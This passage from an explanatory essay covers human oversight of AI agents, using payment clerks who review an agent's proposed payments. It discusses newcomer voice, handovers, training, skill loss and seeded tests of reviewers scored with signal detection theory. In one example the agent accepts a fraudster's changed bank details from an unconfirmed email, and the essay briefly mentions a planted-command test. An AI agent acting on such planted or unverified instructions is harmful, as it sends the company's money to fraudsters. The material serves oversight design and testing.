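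Access to the score had small effects. Teams investigated fewer low-risk reports and sent more cases for a less intrusive assessment. These effects were concentrated in the early months. However, the researchers couldn't properly check whether morning and afternoon decisions had followed the same trend before the launch, because the county hadn't recorded precisely which of those earlier meetings were in the morning.

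If people rely on a tool at first and then return to their own judgement, constant turnover might keep a team reliant on it. But Haim and Vaithianathan measured how the county's decisions changed, and didn't follow individual newcomers. The county's teams had different members each time, so someone who joined two years after the launch would probably have worked with colleagues who already gave the score little attention, and might have picked up their habits.

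A tool's influence doesn't always fade with time. After about five years with their tool, Allegheny's staff believed they disagreed with it less than they used to. Managers there discussed overrides every month, whereas the western county told its teams to treat the score as one more piece of information, so management may matter more than time. Less influence isn't always an improvement, because a team that ignores the score will also ignore it when it is right.

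### Do newcomers speak up?

Bransby, Kerrissey and Edmondson (2025), in *Paradise Lost (and Restored?)*, tracked psychological safety, the sense that one can raise a concern or admit a mistake without suffering for it, among more than 10,000 healthcare workers. Those in their first year reported more of it than longer-serving colleagues did, although people with the least standing might be expected to feel least able to object. Newcomers' psychological safety then declined, and the researchers write, in a passage quoted by Roberto (2024), that they "waited years to reach levels comparable to when they arrived". The decline was smaller in departments where people generally felt safe.

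One explanation is that nobody expects newcomers to know how things work, so they can ask questions with little risk of embarrassment. Two years later, the same question may make them look incompetent. Roberto offers two less obvious explanations. Colleagues may warn newcomers to stay quiet because of a previous manager who has since left, or newcomers may argue their first objections badly, fail to persuade anyone and wrongly conclude that nobody wants to hear them. A company can coach newcomers to argue better, but to stop the warnings it has to reassure its longest-serving staff.

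Newcomers can feel safe and still not object. According to *Exploring Newcomer Voice and Silence Dynamics*, they become more willing to point out problems over time, though more slowly if they have settled in well. The simple rule (p × B > C) is consistent with both findings. New clerks personally risk little by objecting, so C is low, but they don't know enough to be confident in their suspicions, so p is low too. Suppose the value of stopping harm (B) is 10. A clerk who starts with p at 10% and C at 2 says nothing. Six months later, with p at 40% and C at 3, the clerk objects. If C later reaches 5, the clerk goes quiet again. Teaching clerks in their first week about past failures would raise p while C is still low.

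Other studies differ on the direction of the change. Among German doctors early in their careers, longer tenure went with lower psychological safety (*Psychological safety, job satisfaction, and the intention to leave*). But *Psychological Safety in Ghana* cites earlier work that found a positive correlation of 0.27, so tenure accounted for about 7% of the variation in psychological safety between people. Halvorsen (2026), in *Years together don’t make speaking up easier*, reports Norwegian research that found no automatic benefit from working together for years. Together, these findings suggest that what happens during people's tenure matters more than its length.

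Managers' early reactions may be important in whether new reviewers keep raising objections. Maryland Smith (2021) describes research by Tangirala and Li, who found that newcomers had many useful ideas in their first six months because they saw things afresh. Newcomers spoke up more each month if their manager encouraged them, but soon stopped if their manager discouraged them. A new reviewer's first objection will often be wrong, and a manager who answers "no, but here's how to check" is more likely to hear the next one.

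### Colleagues who haven't worked together before

Even a reviewer who feels free to object has to deal with a particular person, and when one of them is replaced, the two may be strangers. Aviation provides some evidence that unfamiliarity matters. In the accidents the NTSB reviewed, many crews were on their first day or first flight together. To see whether this was unusual, the agency asked four airlines how long crews typically stayed together. If crews stay together for n days on average, about 1/n of their days together are first days.

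| | Accidents | Estimate for ordinary flights |
|---|---|---|
| First day together | 11 of 15 (73%) | 6.8% and 30.3% (two airlines) |
| First flight together | 7 of 16 (44%) | 2.8% to 10.5% (four airlines) |

Even if the highest estimates were right, chance alone would produce counts this high less than one time in a thousand. But the comparison is rough, because the airlines' figures come from a single month in 1993, after all the accidents had happened, and the NTSB lacked data on familiarity for more than half of its 37 cases. A 1986 simulator experiment by NASA researchers supports the finding. In the same scenario, crews who had recently flown together made fewer serious errors than crews who hadn't.

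Neither result shows that strangers are slower to challenge each other, because they may just coordinate badly or not know each other's habits. Either problem would make it harder for a reviewer to resolve a doubt in ten minutes.

Turnover also matters among the people who decide on reviewers' objections. A company with four reviewers and three deciders has 12 possible pairs. Replacing a reviewer creates three new pairs, and replacing a decider creates four. The company could have each new pair work through a practice case together before their first real one, which would take perhaps half an hour.

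### Handing over an open concern

Hospitals have studied handovers closely because one doctor hands patients over to another at every change of shift. Many use I-PASS, a checklist named for its five parts. *Improving Patient Handoffs and Transitions in Care Among Residents* lists these parts. A clerk leaving the payments queue could use the same five to tell the next clerk about a doubt about the agent.

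| Part of I-PASS | Example for the payments agent |
|---|---|
| Illness severity | Urgent, because £48,000 could go to a fraudster on Friday |
| Patient summary | The agent accepted a supplier's new bank details from an email that nobody has confirmed |
| Action list | Phone the supplier on the number from its old invoices, and ask the agent's owner whether it should accept details by email |
| Situation awareness and contingency planning | If the supplier hasn't confirmed by Friday, keep the payment on hold |
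| Synthesis by the receiver | The new clerk repeats the concern and says what they will do about it |

The best-known trial introduced I-PASS, a handover checklist, in nine training programmes for junior doctors in the United States and Canada. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* reports that medical errors fell by 23% and preventable harm to patients by 30%. *Adapting the I-PASS Handoff Program for Emergency Department Inter-Shift Handoffs* gives the starting rates as 24 errors and four cases of preventable harm per 100 admissions, though it puts the fall in errors at 26%. That would mean about six fewer errors and one fewer case of harm per 100 admissions. The programmes also taught staff about handovers and gave them an electronic tool, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the checklist. Other improvements at the hospitals may also have contributed, because the figures compare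 periods before and after the change.

Better handovers don't always lead to measurably better results. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, analysed 705 electronic handovers of surgical patients. Eight of the nine elements they checked had improved, and after 18 months the handovers still followed the I-PASS format much better than before. But rates of readmission and of complications such as urinary infections didn't change significantly. Those outcomes have many causes, so they are a hard test of whether better handovers help. Still, a company shouldn't treat completed handover forms as proof that its reviewers know more.

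Getting people to keep using the checklist is also hard. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* describes this as its main limitation and cites a 2016 study in which a structured electronic form raised trainees' compliance from 73% to 96% and halved communication errors. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* notes that the case for I-PASS is clearer for trainee doctors than for senior ones, so experienced staff may need more persuading.

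Two doctors changing shifts are in the same building, but a reviewer who resigns may leave weeks before a successor arrives. The successor then cannot do the last step of the handover, which is to repeat the concern back and ask about anything unclear. The company could avoid this by having a remaining colleague take over each open concern before the reviewer's last day, then pass it on to the successor.

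A doubt is also easier to dismiss when the reviewer has inherited it from someone else. The finance director may tell a new clerk that the email was their predecessor's worry, and the clerk, who never saw it, will struggle to reply. It would help to keep the objection open in the system, under the new clerk's name, until someone answers the original question. The clerk could then point to the unanswered question without defending someone else's judgement.

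### What to teach a new reviewer

Before launching its tool, Allegheny County gave regular and occasional screeners a three-hour introduction. According to Cheng and Chouldechova, it briefly explained what risk modelling is, how the developers had built the model and how well it predicted. This would have helped staff understand why the score was useful on average, but it couldn't have taught them what the tool's failures looked like in practice, because the tool wasn't yet in use.

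A company whose agent has been running for a year can do better in the same three hours. It could spend the first hour on known failures. Trainees will probably learn more if the trainer shows them each request as it first appeared, mixed with sound requests, and asks them to decide, than if the trainer only describes the failures. Mitchell and colleagues recommend teaching people what kinds of errors to expect, how to tell fluent output from correct output, and how to check claims against outside evidence. The trainer should also include some failures that have never happened, or trainees may learn to look only for the old ones.

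In the second hour, the trainee could pay a few suppliers without the agent. Matching invoices to orders by hand shows a trainee which cases are awkward and how long a proper check takes. The evidence for this exercise is weaker than one might expect, because Allegheny's junior screeners compensated for low scores about as well as colleagues who had worked without the tool. But those screeners still took the calls and looked up the records themselves, and a clerk who only clicks "approve" doesn't get that practice.

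The last hour could cover how to object and the team's open concerns. Trainees can practice pausing the agent and explaining why, ideally to the people who will decide on their real objections, so that they already know each other by then. Some of the practice objections should be mistaken, because trainees need to see that a wrong objection gets a civil answer, and the people deciding may need practice in giving one. A colleague then goes through the open concerns, and the trainee repeats each one back.

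A three-hour course would give a new reviewer specific things to look for and someone to report problems to, and the team could repeat the first hour whenever the agent fails in a new way. It wouldn't make anyone an expert, and even 20 hours of training didn't fully protect doctors from ChatGPT's wrong suggestions.

### Skill loss and rotation

Experienced reviewers can lose their skills even if they stay in the job. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation. The more a system does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the same now applies to AI agents, and that supervising them wears down the skills needed to supervise them.

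The research they cite is suggestive. Studies of sustained AI use report declining skills, weaker critical thinking and less vigilance. Experienced people also rely too much on AI when they work slightly outside their field, as when a developer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language. Evidence that people who wrote essays with a language model showed less connectivity between parts of the brain is further from a reviewer's job, and we can't infer from it whether they would be worse at spotting a fraudulent payment.

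Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent asks for permission to act and has a plan with many steps to follow. This difference explains why supervising an agent is harder, but it doesn't rule out people getting better at it with practice. Allegheny's data don't show whether people adapt, either. Senior screeners made different decisions from junior ones in records that extend more than three years past the launch, which suggests that they kept some of their own judgement. But Cheng and Chouldechova pooled those years, so their results can't show whether the gap was shrinking.

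Skill loss and turnover are worse together. Long-serving clerks may slowly forget how to pay a supplier without the agent, and the people who replace them may never learn. Eventually nobody at the company would understand the work well enough to know when to object.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying work unaided. They also suggest rotating people between tasks, or between versions of the same task with and without AI, to prevent fatigue and overreliance. The two kinds of rotation affect a team's knowledge differently. If a company moves a payments clerk to marketing, the payments team loses what the clerk knew about the agent, just as if the clerk had resigned, and the replacement has to get to know the deciders. A clerk who pays suppliers by hand one week in four stays in the team, keeps in practice and can still tell colleagues about the invoice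 with two bank accounts.

The clerks should take turns, so that three of the four are always reviewing. Even then, the company loses a quarter of its review time, so it would have to hire a fifth clerk or send fewer actions for review.

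## Testing whether reviewers object when they should

A company that pays for a fifth clerk will want to know whether its clerks are stopping harmful payments. The override rate alone is almost useless for judging how well they review, though it is the easiest figure to look up.

### What an override rate leaves out

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 payments in a year and 100 of them are harmful. Each of these three reviewers rejects 1% of the payments.

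| Reviewer | Payments rejected | Harmful payments stopped | Harmless payments blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Right about half of the rejections | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Rejects at random | 100 | 1 | 99 |

Override rates from real use are just as ambiguous. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. Police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases, possibly because the recommendations were good or because the officers had stopped questioning them.

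Trends are a little more informative. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether reviewers disagree less often as they tire, whether their reviews get shorter, and whether they still ask for more information when the stakes rise. If the override rate falls during a single shift, the cause is more likely to be the reviewers than the agent, which probably hasn't improved in a few hours. If the rate falls over a year, improvements in the agent could easily be the cause.

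A company may also be tempted to cut its reviewers when the rate is low. The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion piece by an executive at the software company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent. The executive wants evidence that each checkpoint catches problems, but accepts that some checkpoints may be necessary even if people rarely intervene.

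The company could recheck the reviewers' decisions. Rechecking the 100 rejections would take little time and would reveal the false alarms. The misses are much harder to find. The reviewer in the middle row missed 50 harmful payments among 9,900 approvals, so a colleague would have to recheck about 200 approvals, on average, to find each one.

### Running a seeded test

A seeded test avoids that search because the company plants the bad actions and knows where they are. Regulators have started to suggest tests of this kind. *Human review*, by the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, lists "mystery shopping", in which an organisation deliberately gives reviewers misleading information, as an option to consider. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, Singapore's guidance for companies that deploy agents, recommends attempting forbidden actions before launch. That mainly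 establishes whether a bad action reaches a reviewer, so the company still has to find out how the reviewer responds.

The best source of bad actions for the test is the company's own record of failures and near misses, with the details changed. The bad actions shouldn't be too easy to spot. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes planting 100 errors in psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The first errors were so basic that the test didn't separate good models from better ones, and making harder errors meant deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. A payments test should also include requests with something missing, such as the purchase order. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which doctors checking AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted omissions, and a similar share of the planted errors.

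Next, the testers have to make the actions harmless. The vendor in the planted-command experiment did this by changing only the prompt's text. A payment system could attach a hidden tag that makes the bank connection ignore the request. The testers should also plan for a careful clerk, who may phone the supplier or pause the agent. A tester should answer the call, and someone has to restart a paused agent quickly so that real suppliers get paid.

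Planted actions should then be assigned at random to reviewers and to times across the whole shift, including the last half hour. Otherwise the hard ones may end up late in the day, and their difficulty will be mistaken for reviewer fatigue.

Finally, the testers should record separately whether the reviewer noticed the problem, objected and escalated. Suppose the company plants 40 faulty payments. Clerks notice a problem in 35 and object to 28, rejecting 20 themselves and escalating eight, which stops all 28. A single score of 70% would not show that clerks let more payments through by keeping quiet about their doubts (seven) than by failing to spot a problem (five).

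Noticing is the hardest of these to measure because no click records it. Testers can look for signs of it, such as a clerk opening an old invoice. They can also take a random sample of real and planted payments and ask clerks how likely each one is to be harmful. Asking about every payment would change how clerks review, and asking only about planted ones would reveal the test.

It is worth recording whether reviewers disagree with an output, as well as whether they revise their own ratings. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts judged an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and only 10% of the correct outputs, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. But they revised their own ratings about as often after an error (21%) as after a correct output (17%), so the revisions alone would have suggested that they could barely tell good outputs from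 bad. The experts weren't necessarily holding back, since keeping one's own rating is a sensible response to a wrong output.

How often to repeat the test is an open question. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, mention updates to the AI system and staff changes as possible occasions. They also compare such tests with checklists, which are much cheaper. But a clerk who approves everything could satisfy a checklist item such as "the reviewer knows about automation bias".

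### The margin of error

A result of 28 out of 40 is less precise than it looks. The Wilson interval, a standard range for a percentage from a small sample, is

[p + k²/2n ± k√(p(1 − p)/n + k²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + k²/n)

Here p is the share of planted actions that reviewers stopped, n is the number planted, and k is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.7 and n = 40, the interval is 0.682 ± 0.137, or about 55% to 82%. If clerks had stopped 32 of 40 in the previous quarter, the drop from 80% to 70% could easily be due to chance.

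Scores for individuals are far less precise. A clerk who stops seven of ten has an interval of about 40% to 89%, so the clerk could be a poor reviewer or an excellent one. Estimating a 70% rate to within five points either way would take about 320 planted actions. Even these intervals are too narrow if the 40 results come from four clerks who all saw the same ten payments, because the formula assumes that the results are independent.

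### Separating judgement from reluctance

The share of bad actions that reviewers stop depends on how well they can tell good actions from bad and on how much suspicion they need before they object. Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology, separates these two factors by comparing that share with the share of harmless actions that reviewers reject. To measure the second share, the testers should also plant harmless payments that look slightly odd.

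A hit is an objection to a harmful action, and a false alarm is an objection to a harmless one. The two measures are

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½[z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(70%) is 0.524 and z(10%) is −1.282. A higher d′ ("d prime") means the reviewer is better at telling harmful actions from harmless ones. A higher c means the reviewer needs more evidence to object.

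In this invented example, the same clerks review payments requested by their colleagues and by the finance director.

| Who wants the payment | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague | 70% | 10% | 1.81 | 0.38 |
| The finance director | 50% | 3.5% | 1.81 | 0.91 |

The clerks tell good payments from bad equally well in both cases, but they need more evidence before they contradict the director. We would expect this pattern if pressure makes objecting personally riskier but doesn't impair the clerks' judgement.

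Reviewers who are slower to object also make fewer needless objections. Among 10,000 payments of which 100 are harmful, reviewers with the higher threshold let through 20 more harmful payments and make about 640 fewer needless objections. If a harmful payment costs £50,000 and a needless objection £500, the company loses an extra £1 million and saves about £320,000.

Fatigue can raise c, as pressure does. Suppose tired clerks approve half of their colleagues' payments without reading them and review the rest as before. Their hits fall from 70% to 35% and their false alarms from 10% to 5%, which gives a c of 1.02 and a d′ of 1.26. The drop in d′ suggests that the clerks have stopped reading some payments, though a small test might not detect it.

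The measures also assume that reviewers' suspicions about good and bad actions follow bell curves of equal width, which may not be true. If a clerk rejects no harmless payments, z is infinite. A common fix is to replace the rate of zero with 1/(2N), where N is the number of harmless payments.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied signal detection to people who oversee AI. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, used it in an experiment with 290 people, who judged whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some worked alone, while others saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The groups didn't differ significantly in accuracy or sensitivity (d′), but people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to decide that a theme was present (a lower c). People who knew more about the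 task had a higher d′ but a similar c. If this also applies to people who review agents' actions, expertise will help them recognise a bad payment but won't make them readier to object to it. However, judging sets of words is very different from reviewing payments, and no participant had to contradict a boss.

### Airport screening and rare targets

Airports routinely run seeded tests on the security officers who screen bags. Software adds stored images of guns, knives and bombs to some X-ray images of real bags, then tells the screener whether they caught the fake threat. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that this gives screeners feedback they would otherwise lack and lets them see threats more often. At many airports, screeners who score below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they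 return to work.

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In one artificial baggage-screening task, the share of threats that people missed rose fourfold when the share of bags containing one fell from 50% to 1%, as *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* recounts. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's reluctance to report one (c) was higher by about 1.8 standard deviations, while their ability to tell targets from non-targets (d′) hardly changed. Small studies tended to report the largest shifts, so 1.8 may be an overestimate. Professionals showed no reliable advantage over novices.

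This evidence is indirect, since it comes from people searching images, but it makes c harder to interpret. An agent's reviewers may have a high c because nearly every action they see is fine, even if nobody has pressured them. Comparing them with colleagues who see equally few bad actions would help separate the two explanations.

Seeding also changes the behaviour it measures. If a clerks' queue has 2,000 payments a week, two of them harmful, adding 40 bad ones raises the harmful share from 0.1% to about 2%. Clerks will probably be more suspicious that week, so their score will overstate how well they usually do. Planting a few bad payments every week gives a more accurate result than an annual exercise, because it tests clerks under their normal conditions.

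Feedback affects reviewers too. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, tested this with 290 people who looked for cancerous blood cells in images. One image in three had a known answer, and participants learned whether they had got it right. Throughout the experiment, 20% of the other images showed cancerous cells. When 20% of the known images did too, participants who answered yes or no missed more than a third of the cancerous cells in the other images. Raising the share among the known images to 50% reduced the misses but increased the false alarms. A company could therefore make its reviewers more or less suspicious by changing the share of seeded actions that are bad, and should choose that share by comparing the harm from misses with the harm from false alarms.

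Caruso and colleagues found that people became even more reluctant to report rare targets when they got feedback after every decision, presumably because most of the feedback confirmed that no target was there. They also describe earlier experiments in which a short burst of frequent targets, with feedback, made people more willing to report targets in the search that followed. Clerks could start each shift with ten practice payments, half of them bad, and see the answers immediately. Nobody seems to have tried this with people who review AI agents' actions.

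Seeding isn't always the best use of money. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting test cases did not help people detect more cancers than having two people read each scan. If a company adds reviewers, it should let any one of them stop an action rather than require a majority vote, although this causes more false alarms. Epping and colleagues point out that when each person is more likely to be wrong than right, a majority is wrong even more often. If three reviewers each catch 40% of bad actions independently, a majority catches 35%, while at least one of them catches 78%.

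Airport tests can mislead in other ways. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of the composite images and found that 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Screeners at that airport caught 88% of the fake threats. Even if they had caught every unrealistic one, they would have caught 82% of the rest, so the flaws can't account for most of the score. But screeners might learn to look for the flaws. The score also leaves out false alarms, so a screener who flagged every bag would get 100%.

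### Comparing rank, length of service and time on shift

To measure the effect of rank, the testers can randomly put the finance director's name on half of the planted payments, both harmful and harmless, and a colleague's name on the rest. The director has to agree to this and promise not to chase the payments. Each clerk sees payments under both names, so differences in skill cancel out. If the director's name raises junior clerks' c more than senior clerks', the authority gradient is a likely reason.

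Time on shift is also easy to randomise, but length of service isn't, so the testers should at least give new and long-serving clerks the same payments to review. Even then, the two groups may differ because some people who disliked the job have already left. The table gives a suggested starting point for each pattern.

| Pattern | Likely explanation | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Higher c for the director's payments, similar d′ | Pressure from rank | Hide who wants the payment until the clerk has decided |
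| Lower d′ among new clerks | They don't know how the agent tends to fail | Practice on past failures |
| Higher c among new clerks, similar d′ | They aren't sure they are allowed to object | Practise objecting to the people who decide |
| Higher c among long-serving clerks, similar d′ | Nobody answered their earlier objections, or they rarely see a bad payment | Answer the open objections, and start shifts with practice payments |
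| Lower d′ late in the shift | They have stopped reading closely | More breaks or a shorter queue |
| Low d′ in every group | The requests lack the necessary facts | Show the supplier's records beside each request |

It is hard to establish that d′ is similar for colleagues and the director. Suppose the figures for each came from 40 harmful and 200 harmless payments. The 95% interval for the difference in c would run from about 0.2 to 0.9, so the director's name probably did make clerks more reluctant to object. But the interval for the difference in d′ would run from about −0.7 to 0.7, so a real change in judgement would still be possible. If the separate record of what clerks noticed shows that they noticed as many problems in the director's payments but objected to fewer, pressure is a better explanation than a change in judgement.

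A company that compares many groups will find some differences by chance. It should decide beforehand which one or two comparisons matter most, and repeat the test before reorganising anyone's work.

### Gaming and punishment

Clerks may learn to spot planted payments by an odd reference number or a supplier with no history, and they may warn one another. The testers can check for this by occasionally asking clerks to guess which payments were planted. If the guesses are better than chance, the testers need new planted payments. Managers can also cheat by choosing easy payments that make their team look good, so someone outside the department should choose the payments.

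Reviewers should know that the company runs these tests, though not when. If they discover it by accident, they may reasonably feel tricked. People may also dismiss a real emergency as a test, especially those who receive escalations. The testers should identify a planted payment as soon as the decision is on record, and everyone should treat everything as real until the testers say otherwise.

Using the scores to punish people would undermine the test. Suppose the company plants ten bad payments per clerk each quarter and disciplines anyone who stops fewer than seven. A clerk who stops 80% in the long run has a 12% chance of failing in any quarter and a 40% chance of failing at least once in a year. Clerks who fear this have a reason to reject anything unusual, which lowers c without improving d′. They also have a reason to hide that they noticed a problem and kept quiet, because that sounds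 worse than missing it, and the company would then lose its best evidence of pressure.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers can reuse the data for performance evaluations. When a reviewer misses a test, they suggest a break, a change of task or retraining. The EDPS advises organisations to ask why the system let an error through before blaming the person on duty. As with objection records, managers should see only the team's figures. If clerks missed a planted payment because the request didn't show the supplier's old bank details, the company should add those details and tell the clerks that their results led to the change.
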